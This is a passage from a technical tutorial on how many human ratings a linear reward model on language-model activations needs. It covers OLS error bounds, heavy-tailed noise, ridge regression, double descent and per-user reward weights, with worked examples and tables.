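The rate can also fail with many more examples than features, even if the linear model is correct. Suppose a feature equals 1 for 1% of responses and 0 for the rest. A sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing none with that feature. All the sampled inputs then lie in the hyperplane where the feature is zero, so the sample can't be used to estimate the feature's coefficient, even if the labels are perfectly accurate.

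Mourtada calls an input distribution degenerate if some linear combination of the features is exactly zero with positive probability. A single yes-or-no feature is enough. For any degenerate distribution, the minimax risk is infinite at every sample size. If the combination is zero with probability p, it is zero for all n training inputs with probability pⁿ, and the training data then can't determine its coefficient. That probability may be tiny, but the coefficient may be arbitrarily large, so the expected error has no upper limit.

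The infinite value comes from samples that leave a group empty, when the group means can be any number. Such samples are rare. With ten equally common groups and 100 examples, they make up only about 0.03% of samples, and in the rest the expected error for σ² = 1 is about 0.11. If the labels are ratings from 1 to 5, we can guess 3 for an empty group and be wrong by at most 2. Over all samples, such guesses add at most about 0.0001 to the expected error.

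Plain OLS doesn't include such a guess, however. Lecué and Mendelson (2016), in *Performance of empirical risk minimization in linear aggregation*, construct an example in which every label is 1 and the features indicate membership of rare groups. The sample is likely to miss at least one group, and any coefficient for that group then fits the training data equally well. Some least squares solutions therefore have arbitrarily large error, even though all features and labels are between 0 and 1. Setting the coefficients of unseen groups to zero would keep the error small here, but least squares doesn't require this.

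The problem becomes serious when a model has many rare features. In *Nonparametric Regression on Fixed-Cardinality Subsets*, Biau (2026) considers a pharmacologist who tests combinations of three compounds from a library of 20, choosing one of the 1,140 possible combinations at random for each experiment. If the model gives every combination its own mean, 1,140 experiments still leave about 419 combinations untested. A model with only additive effects has 19 coefficients apart from the constant, and far fewer experiments are enough to determine them. In general, Biau shows that a sample of order p·log(2p) is enough to make the fit of p coefficients stable with high probability, where the logarithm accounts for the extra draws needed before the last few directions appear in the sample.

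### The small-ball condition

To guarantee a finite expected error for every β*, the inputs must avoid every hyperplane and must not crowd too closely around one. Mourtada states this as a small-ball condition. For a direction θ, let s be the root mean square of ⟨θ, X⟩. There must be constants C ≥ 1 and α between 0 and 1 such that, for every direction and every t > 0,

P(|⟨θ, X⟩| ≤ ts) ≤ (Ct)^α.

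Independent features satisfy the condition if each has a bounded probability density. Yes-or-no features violate it because ⟨θ, X⟩ can be exactly zero with positive probability, while the right-hand side goes to zero with t.

Under this condition, and with n at least 6d/α, the expected excess error of OLS is at most 6C⁴e^(1 + 9/α) times σ²d/n. This constant is at least 130,000, so the result establishes the rate but is useless for choosing a sample size. Mourtada gets a sharper upper bound, (σ²d/n)(1 + Kd/n), by also assuming a limit on the fourth moment of the length of the rescaled inputs. The simple rule is therefore correct to leading order for a much wider class of inputs than the normal distribution. But K, which depends on C, α and the fourth-moment limit, is at least 500,000, so the theorem guarantees an error within 10% of σ²d/n only with more than five million examples per feature.

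### How bad an unlucky sample can be

An expected error is an average over samples, and a user has only one sample. El Hanchi, Maddison and Erdogdu (2024), in *Minimax Linear Regression under the Quantile Risk*, instead study the error that a method exceeds with probability at most δ. They prove that OLS is exactly minimax by this measure too if the noise is normal. If the inputs also have finite fourth moments and the sample is large enough, this error is of order

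σ²(d + log(1/δ))/n.

The formula has the same form as the bound for fixed inputs. For δ below 1/8, no method can beat this order in the worst case, so the log(1/δ) term is unavoidable.

Degenerate inputs do much less harm here. El Hanchi and colleagues show that the minimax error is infinite only if δ is no larger than the probability that the sample fails to determine the coefficients. For the ten groups and 100 examples, that probability is 0.03%, so the minimax error at 99% confidence is still finite. The probability falls exponentially as n grows.

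Hsu and colleagues give an upper bound with explicit constants. For a well-specified model, with probability at least 1 − 3e⁻ᵗ, the excess error is at most

σ²(d + 2√(dt) + 2t)/n,

plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n. They make three assumptions:

- The noise is sub-Gaussian, which means that large values are no more likely than under a normal distribution of a certain variance. That variance takes the place of σ² in the bound.
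- No rescaled input is longer than ρ√d for some constant ρ, where √d is the root mean square length. This limits how much influence any one input can have.
- The sample size is greater than 6ρ²d(log d + t).

For 99% confidence, t is about 5.7. With d = 10, the factor d + 2√(dt) + 2t is 36.5, so the bound is 3.7 times the expected error of σ²d/n. With normal noise and a very large sample, the error that OLS exceeds in 1% of samples is 23.2σ²/n, so the bound is about 57% too high. The required sample size is also conservative, since the theorem needs more than 480 examples even for ten equally common groups, where ρ has its lowest possible value of 1.

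### Noise with heavy tails

The logarithmic form depends on large noise values being very rare. If we know only that the noise has a finite variance, OLS can do much worse in an unlucky sample, even with normal inputs. Lecué and Mendelson prove this with noise that is almost always zero. For a chosen x ≥ 1, each label is off by √(xn) with probability 1/(xn), up or down with equal probability, so the variance is xn/(xn) = 1.

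With n = 1,000, d = 10 and x = 100, one label in 100,000 is wrong, by about 316. In 99% of samples, no label is wrong and OLS recovers the coefficients exactly. In the other 1%, a single wrong label raises the excess error to about 1, or 100 times the average. With normal noise of the same variance, the excess error would exceed about 0.023 in only 1% of samples.

More generally, Lecué and Mendelson show that for each x there is a noise distribution of this kind for which the error exceeds a constant times xσ²d/n with probability at least a constant divided by x. At confidence level 1 − δ, the error can therefore grow in proportion to 1/δ instead of log(1/δ). They also prove a matching upper bound for noise that is independent of the inputs. This bound needs a weaker small-ball condition than Mourtada's, which requires that in every direction at least a fixed share of inputs be at least a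 fixed fraction of the root mean square away from zero. Many yes-or-no features satisfy the weaker condition if they are not too rare.

Ratings from 1 to 5 cannot contain an error of 316, because no rating is more than 4 points from its mean. Bounded noise like this is always sub-Gaussian. Heavy tails are a greater concern for labels without fixed limits, such as response times or amounts of money.

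For such labels, other methods are safer than OLS. El Hanchi and colleagues analyse a min-max procedure that clips extreme values when it compares candidate coefficient vectors. If the inputs have finite fourth moments and the sample is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error is of order σ²(d + log(1/δ))/n, for any noise whose variance is at most σ² at every input. So with heavy-tailed noise, OLS remains minimax for expected error when the model is well specified, but not for error at a high confidence level.

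## Calculating how many ratings a linear reward model needs

The formula for normally distributed features also works in reverse. We can set σ²d/(n − d − 1) equal to the largest excess error we are willing to accept, e, and solve for the sample size:

n = d + 1 + σ²d/e.

The calculation goes in this order:

1. Fix the features, and so d, before looking at the ratings that will go into the fit.
2. Choose the tolerated excess error e, in squared rating points.
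3. Estimate the noise variance σ², either from responses that several people have rated or from a pilot fit.
4. Solve for n, the number of independent rated responses.

### A worked example with 4,096 features

Take a linear reward model on the 4,096 activations of a frozen LLaMA 7B. Liu and colleagues list the same number for Mistral 7B, and *reward-lens* gives it for a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. With σ² = 1 and e = 0.05,

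n = 4,096 + 1 + 4,096/0.05 = 86,017.

Lowering e from 0.05 to 0.01 raises n from 86,017 ratings to 413,697. The typical gap between the fitted score and the best linear score then falls from √0.05, or about 0.22 points, to 0.1 points. With 50,000 ratings, the typical gap would still exceed 0.1 points.

Each feature needs about 1 + σ²/e ratings. When σ² = 1, that is 21 for e = 0.05 and 101 for e = 0.01. A 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 8,192 activations, so it needs 172,033 ratings for e = 0.05. Only the ratio of e to σ² matters, so converting a five-point scale to a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't change the answer.

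A sensible value of e depends on how much the ratings vary. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) contains 21,362 responses, each rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness ratings have a standard deviation of 1.27, so an excess error of 0.05 is about 3% of their variance. Complexity ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.70, so the same error is 10% of their variance.

If 86,017 ratings are too expensive, we can reduce d instead. Sudjianto and Burakov compare a fit on all d features with a fit on r combinations of them, chosen in advance. The smaller fit may miss part of the true score, but for normally distributed features it still has the lower error if the mean square of the missed part is below σ²(d − r)/(n − d − 1). With 86,017 ratings, 1,024 combinations therefore beat all 4,096 features if that mean square is below 0.0375 squared points. With 413,697 ratings,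 the limit falls to 0.0075.

### Estimating the noise in advance

If two people independently rate the same response, half the average squared difference between their ratings estimates σ². With 200 responses rated twice and normal noise, the estimate's standard deviation is 10% of σ². Estimating σ² from the residuals of a pilot fit takes far more data, because a fit with 4,096 features leaves no residuals until there are more than 4,096 ratings.

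The HelpSteer2 ratings show how much the noise estimate can change the required sample size. Wang, Dong and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with a weighted kappa, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared disagreement on a response to the average expected from unrelated ratings. If all annotators have the same mean and spread, the noise variance is (1 − kappa) times the variance of the ratings. For helpfulness, kappa was 0.465 at first, 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable annotators, and 0.791 in the final dataset. If we treat 1.27 as the standard deviation of a single rating at every stage, the noise variance falls from 0.86 to 0.47 to 0.34. The sample size needed for 4,096 features and e = 0.05 then falls from about 75,000 to 43,000 to 32,000.

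Part of this fall, however, comes from discarding ratings that disagreed. The team collected up to five ratings for a response but kept the three in closest agreement, then dropped about 10% of the samples because annotators still disagreed by more than 2 points. In all, it discarded about half of the annotations. A noise variance of 0.34 is therefore too low for a project that keeps every rating. The estimate also excludes the contested responses, which a reward model will still have to score.

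The estimate of σ² also depends on how differences between raters are treated. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) notes that annotators in its dataset use their own scales, so their raw ratings may not be comparable. If one rater is always a point harsher than another, that gap adds to the squared difference between their ratings. It belongs in σ² if the main data collection will assign raters at random, but not if the model includes a coefficient for each rater.

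### More responses or more ratings per response

A fixed budget of N ratings can cover N different responses, or N/m responses with m ratings each. Averaging m independent ratings reduces the noise variance to σ²/m, but the fit then has only N/m inputs. Putting both changes into the formula gives

expected excess error = σ²d/(N − m(d + 1)).

With N = 86,017, d = 4,096 and σ² = 1, the error is 0.050 for one rating per response, 0.059 for four and 0.091 for ten. At twenty it reaches 1.00, because there are only about 4,300 responses to determine 4,096 coefficients. At the training inputs, the error would be σ²d/N however many ratings each response received. Repetition raises the error on new inputs only because the ratings cover fewer responses, so the increase is small when there are many more responses than features.

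Rating each item several times increases the error more for the video dataset in *Aligning Human Sense* (2026). Four annotators rated each of its 8,799 videos, giving 35,196 ratings for each attribute. For 4,096 features and σ² = 1, the formula gives an error of 0.218. The same number of ratings spread over 35,196 videos would give 0.132.

This comparison assumes that new responses are free. If producing a response costs as much as rating it once, the budget for 86,017 responses with one rating each also pays for about 28,700 responses with five ratings each, and the error falls from 0.050 to 0.033. Repeating ratings can therefore be the better choice when responses are expensive to produce, such as videos or answers written by experts.

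Repeated ratings also provide a direct estimate of σ² that doesn't depend on the linear model. If the variance estimated from the fit's residuals is much larger, the relation is probably not linear. Only a small fraction of the responses need a second rating. If the total stays at 86,017 ratings, rating 1,000 of the responses twice estimates σ² to within about 4.5% and raises the error only from 0.050 to about 0.051.

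### How large rating datasets are

The closest published match to this calculation is ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues built on Llama 3 8B (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024). They stored the frozen model's activations and used an ordinary linear regression solver to predict 19 attributes from them. Wang, He and colleagues later trained a nonlinear reward model on the same training data, which they put at 569,000 samples (*Diffusion Reward Models*, 2026).

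That total is larger than 413,697, but each sample has ratings for only some of the attributes. Every attribute has its own 4,096 coefficients, and only the ratings of that attribute help estimate them. The largest source, UltraFeedback, has 240,000 samples rated by GPT-4, while one of the smallest, Argilla-OpenOrca, has 13,000.

Other recent datasets vary just as widely:

- Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, extracted 186,000 labels from users' replies to a chatbot, on a four-level scale of satisfaction.
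- Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FIRM-Video*, scored 29,348 generated videos on three attributes, which gives 88,044 scores in total.
- *HelpSteer* (2023), the predecessor of HelpSteer2, has 37,120 rated responses.

The table shows the error the formula would give for a linear fit with 4,096 features on each dataset, if all examples were independent. Each error is relative to the noise in that dataset's labels.

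| Dataset | Labels per attribute | Excess error ÷ σ² | Typical error ÷ σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, in ArmoRM | 240,000 | 0.017 | 0.13 |
| WildReward | 186,000 | 0.023 | 0.15 |
| HelpSteer | 37,120 | 0.124 | 0.35 |
| FIRM-Video | 29,348 | 0.162 | 0.40 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,362 | 0.237 | 0.49 |
| Argilla-OpenOrca, in ArmoRM | 13,000 | 0.460 | 0.68 |

None of them reaches an excess error of 0.01σ², and only UltraFeedback and WildReward get below 0.05σ². Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that reward models trained on several attributes are weak because of this shortage of ratings. They say that human ratings are hard to collect in large numbers and that AI ratings are often of low quality.

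Label noise matters as well as the number of labels, and it differs between these datasets. HelpSteer has one annotator per response, while HelpSteer2 has at least three. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on each dataset. It chose the better response in 88.8% of benchmark comparisons after training on HelpSteer2, but only 66.1% after training on the larger HelpSteer. Less noise is one likely reason, but HelpSteer2 also has responses from stronger and more varied models. Training changed the whole network in both cases, so the result doesn't test the formula.

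### Counting dependent examples as independent

The n in the formula is the number of independent examples, and several responses to one prompt usually aren't independent. The FIRM-Video scores come from only 3,012 prompts, with about ten videos per prompt. For instruction following, all videos from a prompt are scored with the same checklist, so a badly chosen question affects all their scores.

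If each prompt has k responses whose label errors have a correlation of ρ, the error at the training inputs lies between (1 − ρ) and (1 + (k − 1)ρ) times σ²d/n. With ten videos per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the upper limit is 2.8 times the usual error, as if there were about 10,500 videos instead of 29,348. The upper limit applies to features that are the same for every video from a prompt, such as the prompt's subject.

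The inputs can also be too similar. If the ten videos from each prompt had almost the same activations, their ratings would be like ten ratings of one input. Least squares would then have effectively 3,012 distinct inputs, too few to determine 4,096 coefficients.

Peng and colleagues found evidence that the variety of raters also matters. They built pairs of training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other. At every size, the reward model trained on more users performed better. We would expect this if labels from one user share errors, although more users probably also bring more varied prompts.

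A test set can hide the problem if it contains other responses to the training prompts. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by keeping all responses to a question on the same side of the split. Their dataset has 25,008 yes-or-no labels, but these cover 1,042 questions, of which only 417 are for training. Splitting by question ensures that the test uses new questions, but the training labels are still not independent because many of them share a question.

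### Other common mistakes

Using the training error as σ² underestimates the number of ratings needed. In a pilot with 5,000 ratings and 4,096 features, the expected training error is only 0.18σ². If σ² is 1, using 0.18 in its place in the formula for e = 0.05 gives a sample size of about 19,000 instead of 86,000. Dividing the residual sum of squares by n − d instead of n corrects the underestimate of σ².

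Suppose we use the same ratings to choose features and to fit their coefficients. If none of 4,096 uncorrelated features is useful and we keep the 100 with the largest estimated coefficients, the expected excess error in a large sample is about 684σ²/n. This is nearly seven times the 100σ²/n for 100 features chosen in advance, because the features we keep are those whose estimated coefficients happened to contain the most noise.

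Training the network that computes the features can cause a similar problem. In Multi-Head ProbeRM, Wang and colleagues adapted their language model to 95,017 preference pairs and then drew the 9,400 pairs for the linear fits from the same set. The ratings were new, but the features had already adapted to human preferences about those responses. Wang and colleagues validated on 600 pairs whose questions appeared in neither stage. Sudjianto and Burakov exclude features adapted to the labels from their exact results. It is safer to choose the features on one part of the data and count only the rest in n.

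Some responses get noisier ratings than others. In repeated ratings from HelpSteer2, Wang, He and colleagues found that annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by at least 2 points for 43% of responses, and that 24% of responses received both low and high ratings. A pilot that covers only uncontroversial responses will therefore underestimate σ². Noise matters most at responses with high leverage. Leverage depends only on the features, so we can compute it before anyone rates a response and make sure the pilot includes some high-leverage responses.

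### Checking the formula by simulation

Sudjianto and Burakov tested the formula with five features and 20,000 simulated training sets at each sample size. They drew the features from a normal distribution, a uniform distribution, which has no extreme values, and a multivariate t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails. The table gives the simulated excess error divided by the value from the formula.

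| Distribution of features | n = 12 | n = 27 | n = 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.005 | 1.003 | 1.000 |
| Uniform | 0.903 | 0.951 | 0.979 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1.354 | 1.197 | 1.070 |

With 95 examples, the simulation has 19 per feature, close to the 21 in the worked example. If heavy tails raised the error by 7% in the worked example too, keeping the excess error at 0.05 would take about 92,000 ratings instead of 86,017. But a simulation with five features is weak evidence about a language model's 4,096 activations, whose distribution may be quite different.

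We can check whether the formula holds for the real features without collecting any ratings. The exact error, (σ²/n)·E[Tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σ)], depends on the labels only through σ². So we can run a large pool of unrated responses through the language model, estimate Σ from the whole pool, and compute the trace for random subsets of size n. If the average trace is well above nd/(n − d − 1), its value for normal features, we need more ratings than the formula gives.

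## What to do when there are nearly as many features as samples

In the worked example with 4,096 features, 86,017 ratings gave an expected excess error of 0.05. With 10,000 ratings the error is 0.69, and with 5,000 it is 4.5. On a scale from 1 to 5, guessing 3 for every response has an excess error of at most 4, so OLS with 5,000 ratings does worse than this constant guess. Anyone who can't collect more ratings has to change the fit by estimating fewer directions, shrinking the coefficients, or adding features until they far outnumber the ratings.

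### Compressing the features

Suppose we replace the d features X with r combinations of them, Z = AX, and choose the matrix A before looking at the labels. Let w be the coefficients of the best linear predictor from Z. It misses part of the true score, u = ⟨β*, X⟩ − ⟨w, Z⟩, and B is the mean square of that part. The labels are then

Y = ⟨w, Z⟩ + u + ε.

Because w is the best choice, u is uncorrelated with every entry of Z. For jointly normal features this makes u independent of Z, so it acts as extra noise with variance B. What remains is an ordinary regression with r features and noise variance σ² + B. Its fit misses the best predictor from Z by r(σ² + B)/(n − r − 1) on average, and that predictor misses the true score by B. The total, which Sudjianto and Burakov derive, is

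expected excess error = B + r(σ² + B)/(n − r − 1).

To compare this with the fit on all d features, rewrite it as ((n − 1)B + rσ²)/(n − r − 1) and require it to be less than σ²d/(n − d − 1). After cross-multiplying, the σ² terms combine into σ²(d − r)(n − 1) and the factor n − 1 cancels. This gives the limit on B from the previous section. Solved for n, it means that compression wins only if

n < d + 1 + σ²(d − r)/B.

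Take 256 combinations of the 4,096 activations, with σ² = 1 and B = 0.05. The threshold is 80,897 ratings.

| Ratings | All 4,096 features | 256 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | no unique fit | 0.204 |
| 5,000 | 4.54 | 0.107 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.078 |
| 40,000 | 0.114 | 0.057 |
| 80,897 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 200,000 | 0.021 | 0.051 |

The compressed fit can't get below 0.05, however many ratings we add.

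B is unknown in practice, so the usual test is to compare the two fits on ratings that neither fit used. A common choice of combinations is the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. We can compute them from unrated responses, so the formula still applies. However, the score may depend on low-variance directions that this choice leaves out.

Dropping features at random doesn't work. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) analyzes regression on a random subset of p features from D uncorrelated normal features of equal variance. If D is greater than n + 1, the expected error rises with every feature added until p approaches n, so using no features is best in that range.

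### Ridge regression and effective dimension

Ridge regression keeps all the features but adds a penalty, λ‖β‖², to the average squared miss. To see its effect, choose perpendicular directions along which the inputs are uncorrelated. Let sⱼ be the mean square of the inputs along direction j, and bⱼ the true coefficient there. OLS estimates bⱼ with variance σ²/(nsⱼ). Ridge multiplies the OLS estimate by sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ), which is close to 1 where sⱼ is much larger than λ and close to 0 where it is much smaller. Hsu and colleagues give the resulting expected excess error at the training inputs:

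Σⱼ sⱼbⱼ²(λ/(sⱼ + λ))² + (σ²/n) Σⱼ (sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ))².

The first sum is the squared bias, which comes from ridge shrinking part of the true score away. The second is the variance, which comes from the noise that ridge still fits. At λ = 0 the bias is zero and the variance is σ²d/n.

With a positive λ, each direction counts as a fraction sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ) of a coefficient. The sum of these fractions, Tr(Σ(Σ + λI)⁻¹), is the effective dimension. The variance is σ²/n times the sum of their squares, so it is at most σ²/n times the effective dimension.

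Suppose 256 directions have variance 1 and the other 3,840 have variance 0.001. The high-variance directions carry a score with mean square 1, and the rest add 0.05. With 10,000 ratings, σ² = 1 and λ = 0.01, the effective dimension is 603, and the squared fractions add up to 283. Ridge has a variance of 0.028 and a squared bias of 0.041, for a total error of 0.070. OLS has an error of 0.41 at the same inputs. Ridge does about as well here as keeping only the 256 high-variance directions, and it doesn't require choosing a cutoff.

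Hsu and colleagues prove a bound for new inputs. The sample size it requires depends on the effective dimension instead of d, so the bound also covers fits with more features than examples.

Effective dimension also limits methods other than ridge. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality for linear rules* considers every method whose predictions are weighted sums of the labels, with coefficients drawn at random from an ellipsoid. The method with the lowest average error is ridge with λ = σ²/n, applied to features rescaled by the typical size of their coefficients. Its average error, and therefore that of every other such method, is at least σ²/n times the effective dimension of the rescaled features.

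### When the size of the coefficients sets the error

We can also bound the ridge error without knowing the individual variances. Whatever the value of s, sλ²/(s + λ)² is at most λ/4 and (s/(s + λ))² is at most s/(4λ). The error at the training inputs is therefore at most

λ‖β*‖²/4 + σ²Tr(Σ)/(4λn),

where Tr(Σ) is the mean squared length of an input. Define M² as ‖β*‖² times Tr(Σ). The best λ then gives a bound of σM/(2√n), in which d doesn't appear. For new inputs of bounded length, Hsu and colleagues obtain σM/√n plus smaller terms, with M computed from the maximum length, and this matches the lowest possible worst-case error up to a constant factor.

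This bound falls as 1/√n, while the OLS error falls as 1/n, so the OLS error drops to the level of the bound at a sample size of about d²σ²/M². *Multiple Regimes in Learning* (Liang and Srebro, 2010) combines the two rates into a single learning curve with four regimes. The table applies the paper's approximations to d = 4,096, σ² = 1, M² = 100 and a true score with mean square 4.

| Ratings | Approximate error | What determines the error |
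|---|---|---|
| Below 25 | 4 | The fit barely improves on predicting zero |
| 25 to 100 | M²/n | The norm, with noise still unimportant |
| 100 to 168,000 | σM/√n | The norm and the noise |
| Above 168,000 | σ²d/n | The dimension and the noise |

Liang and Srebro proved a simpler version, which lacks the second regime, for a method that estimates each coefficient separately. They call the four-regime curve for full regression "speculation".

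The norm helps only when M² is small compared with σ²d. If all 4,096 features had variance 1 and the score still had mean square 4, M² would be 16,384. The crossover would come at 1,024 ratings, which is fewer than OLS needs for a unique solution.

### Learning curves slower than 1/n

Feature variances may fall off gradually, with no clear gap between strong and weak directions. Suppose the i-th largest variance is i⁻ᵃ for some a > 1, and the true coefficients are all of similar size. Ridge estimates roughly the first k directions, those with variance above λ. This costs a variance of about σ²k/n, and the remaining directions contribute a bias of order k^−(a−1). More data lets us lower λ and raise k. The two errors balance when k is about n^(1/a), which gives

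excess error of order n^−(a−1)/a.

For a = 2, the error falls as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many examples. For a = 1.5, it falls as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many. With a = 2 and 4,096 features, the 1/n rate returns only when k reaches 4,096, at around 17 million examples.

In *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, Lin, Wu and colleagues proved this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for normally distributed inputs. They fitted the model with a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients after each example. They offer the result as a possible explanation for the power laws observed in large neural networks. For language models, they cite two estimates of the exponent for data size, 0.28 and 0.37. In the linear model these would correspond to values of *a* of about 1.4 and 1.6, but language models aren't linear regressions, so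 the similarity is only suggestive.

The exponent also depends on how fast the score's coefficients shrink. If they shrink fast enough that the sum of their squares stays finite as features are added, the bias is at most of order λ and the rate improves to n^(−a/(a+1)). For a = 2 that is n^(−2/3). Hsu and colleagues obtain the same rate for fitting smooth periodic curves.

Extrapolating from a pilot study can therefore overestimate how much more data will help. Suppose 10,000 ratings give an excess error of 0.2. If the error falls as 1/n, 100,000 ratings will reduce it to 0.02, but if it falls as n^−1/2, they will reduce it only to 0.063.

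### More features than examples

When the features outnumber the examples, minimum-norm interpolation picks the shortest coefficient vector that reproduces the labels exactly, which is also the limit of ridge as λ goes to zero. Belkin and colleagues calculated its exact error for uncorrelated normal features with variance 1. Let S be the mean square of the part of the score carried by the p features in the fit, and B the mean square of the rest. For p ≥ n + 2,

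expected excess error = B + S(1 − n/p) + (σ² + B)n/(p − n − 1).

The shortest solution is a weighted sum of the n training inputs, so it lies in the n-dimensional space they span. On average, that space contains a fraction n/p of the squared length S of the true coefficient vector. The remaining S(1 − n/p) is error even if the labels have no noise.

The last term is the OLS formula with n and p exchanged. When p is close to n, some combination of the training inputs is nearly zero, and fitting the noise in the same combination of the labels requires very large coefficients. When p is much larger than n, the inputs are almost perpendicular to each other, and small coefficients are enough to fit the noise.

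Belkin and colleagues plot the error for 40 examples, σ² = 0.04 and 100 available features that together carry a score with mean square 1. For random subsets of the features, their formula gives:

| Features used (p) | Expected excess error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.68 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
| 39 to 41 | infinite |
| 42 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 1.53 |
| 80 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.63 |

This second fall in the error is called double descent. In this example, using all 100 features gives a lower error than using any smaller number chosen at random. This is true whenever (S + B)/σ² exceeds D/(D − n − 1), which is 1.7 here.

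Knowing which features matter helps much more. If the squared coefficients fall as 1/j², OLS on the first 14 features in that order has an excess error of only 0.079. Belkin and colleagues also cite related work in which the peak disappears when ridge uses the best penalty.

Without a penalty, more ratings can make the fit worse. With 4,096 equally strong features, a true score with mean square 1, and noise variance σ² = 1, the error of the minimum-norm fit rises from 1.47 with 2,000 ratings to 42 with 4,000.

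Equal variances are an unfavourable case because there is no high-variance direction in which the score can stand out. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (Li and Sonthalia, 2026) studies the error as d/n grows when one direction has a larger variance than the others. If that direction has as much variance as all the others combined, and the score depends on it alone, the excess error goes to zero even though the fit reproduces every noisy label. If the score also depends on other directions, some error remains.

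In an intermediate case, where the dominant direction has about d/n times the variance of the others, the error grows without limit, roughly as a quarter of d/n. Li and Sonthalia call this catastrophic overfitting. But the mean square of the score also grows, at about d/n, so the fit still has only a quarter of the error of predicting zero.

### What d means for a neural reward model

Developers often train all or part of a reward model's network, not just the final linear score. The number of parameters is then a poor guide to how much data they need, because training starts from a network that already computes useful features and usually changes it in limited ways. If d were the number of parameters, a model with 8 billion of them would need more than 8 billion examples before the OLS formula gave a finite error. The training procedure can also act as a penalty. Lin and colleagues attribute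 the low variance in their linear model to the shrinkage caused by a single pass of gradient descent.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the change explicitly by freezing a weight matrix and adding the product of two thin trainable matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix and rank 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) also shares one thin matrix across all users' reward models and fits only the other separately for each user. But we can't just use 65,536 as d, because LoRA changes the features in response to the labels.

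Even with frozen features, two models of the same size can need very different amounts of data. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted two personalised reward models to the same 4,096 activations from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Both used up to 20 shared reward directions. LoRe, an existing method, predicted 99.5% of the training comparisons but only 61% of new ones. The other method, which penalised the size of the reward directions, predicted 72.5% of the training comparisons and 67% of new ones. The original reward model scored 64% without further fitting. The difference between the two methods came from the penalty, since they had almost the same number of coefficients.

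### A few weights per user

Personalised rewards are a practical use of low dimension. Fitting 4,096 coefficients separately for each user would take tens of thousands of answers from every one of them. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, instead assume that users differ only in how they weigh K shared reward directions. A user's reward is

r(x, y) = w₁v₁ᵀφ(x, y) + … + w_K v_Kᵀφ(x, y),

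where φ(x, y) holds the 4,096 activations, everyone shares the directions v₁, …, v_K, and only the weights w₁, …, w_K belong to the user. With K = 8 and 200 users, the model has 32,768 shared coefficients and 1,600 personal ones, compared with 819,200 for separate fits. A new user adds only eight.

Bose and colleagues learned the directions from one group of users, froze them, and fitted weights for new users from a few comparisons each:

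- For simulated users with very different tastes, nine comparisons gave 93.3% accuracy on new pairs, against 86.4% for a single reward shared by everyone.
- For people comparing summaries of Reddit posts, 50 comparisons gave 66.2%, against 60.0%.
- For PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from 75 countries, about four comparisons gave 71.0%, against 61.0%.

Choosing the questions carefully can reduce the number of answers needed. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) have each user compare the pair of responses whose predicted reward difference is most uncertain given the earlier answers, so they collect labels in the directions that the data cover least. Ten to twenty answers were enough to determine a user's weights, and with simulated users, five were enough to beat a standard reward model. Real users preferred the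 personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

The few answers per user don't include the cost of learning the shared directions. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, bound the gap between training loss and loss on new users for m raters who each label n examples. The main term is of order

√((W/n + V)/m),

where W is the variance of the loss within a rater's examples and V is the variance of the average loss between raters. More examples per rater reduce only W/n. For a fixed total of mn examples, the bound is lowest with one example from each rater, although recruiting that many people may be impractical.

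The evidence that real users benefit is weaker than the published accuracies suggest. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code released with LoRe formatted chosen responses as plain text but rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response by its punctuation. Fixing this reduced accuracy on new pairs from about 98% to 59%, no better than the original reward model. After corresponding with Bose and colleagues, Eldagla and colleagues attribute the higher published results to this bug, so the 71.0% for PRISM isn't reliable.

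Eldagla and colleagues then split each user's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal part. Their sample of the Community Alignment dataset had a median of 225 comparisons per user, and removing the personal part changed accuracy on it by less than 0.1 percentage points. They also fitted personal weights for 60 new users, using 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons. This did not beat the common reward at any of these sizes, and with five comparisons it was 1.2 points worse.

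The method can find strong differences between users. When Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Real users may still differ in weaker ways, or in ways that these activations don't represent linearly. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for treating each user's estimated weights as exact, and models the uncertainty in those weights instead.

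We can use the compression rule to calculate how much a user must differ from the common reward before fitting personal weights reduces the error. Suppose we already know the common reward and the eight shared directions, and the user gives n numerical ratings. If the features are normally distributed, leaving out the eight personal weights gives a lower error when the mean square of the personal part of the score is below 8σ²/(n − 9). This limit is 8σ² for 10 ratings, 0.5σ² for 25 and about 0.2σ² for 50.

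## How many pairwise comparisons a preference model needs

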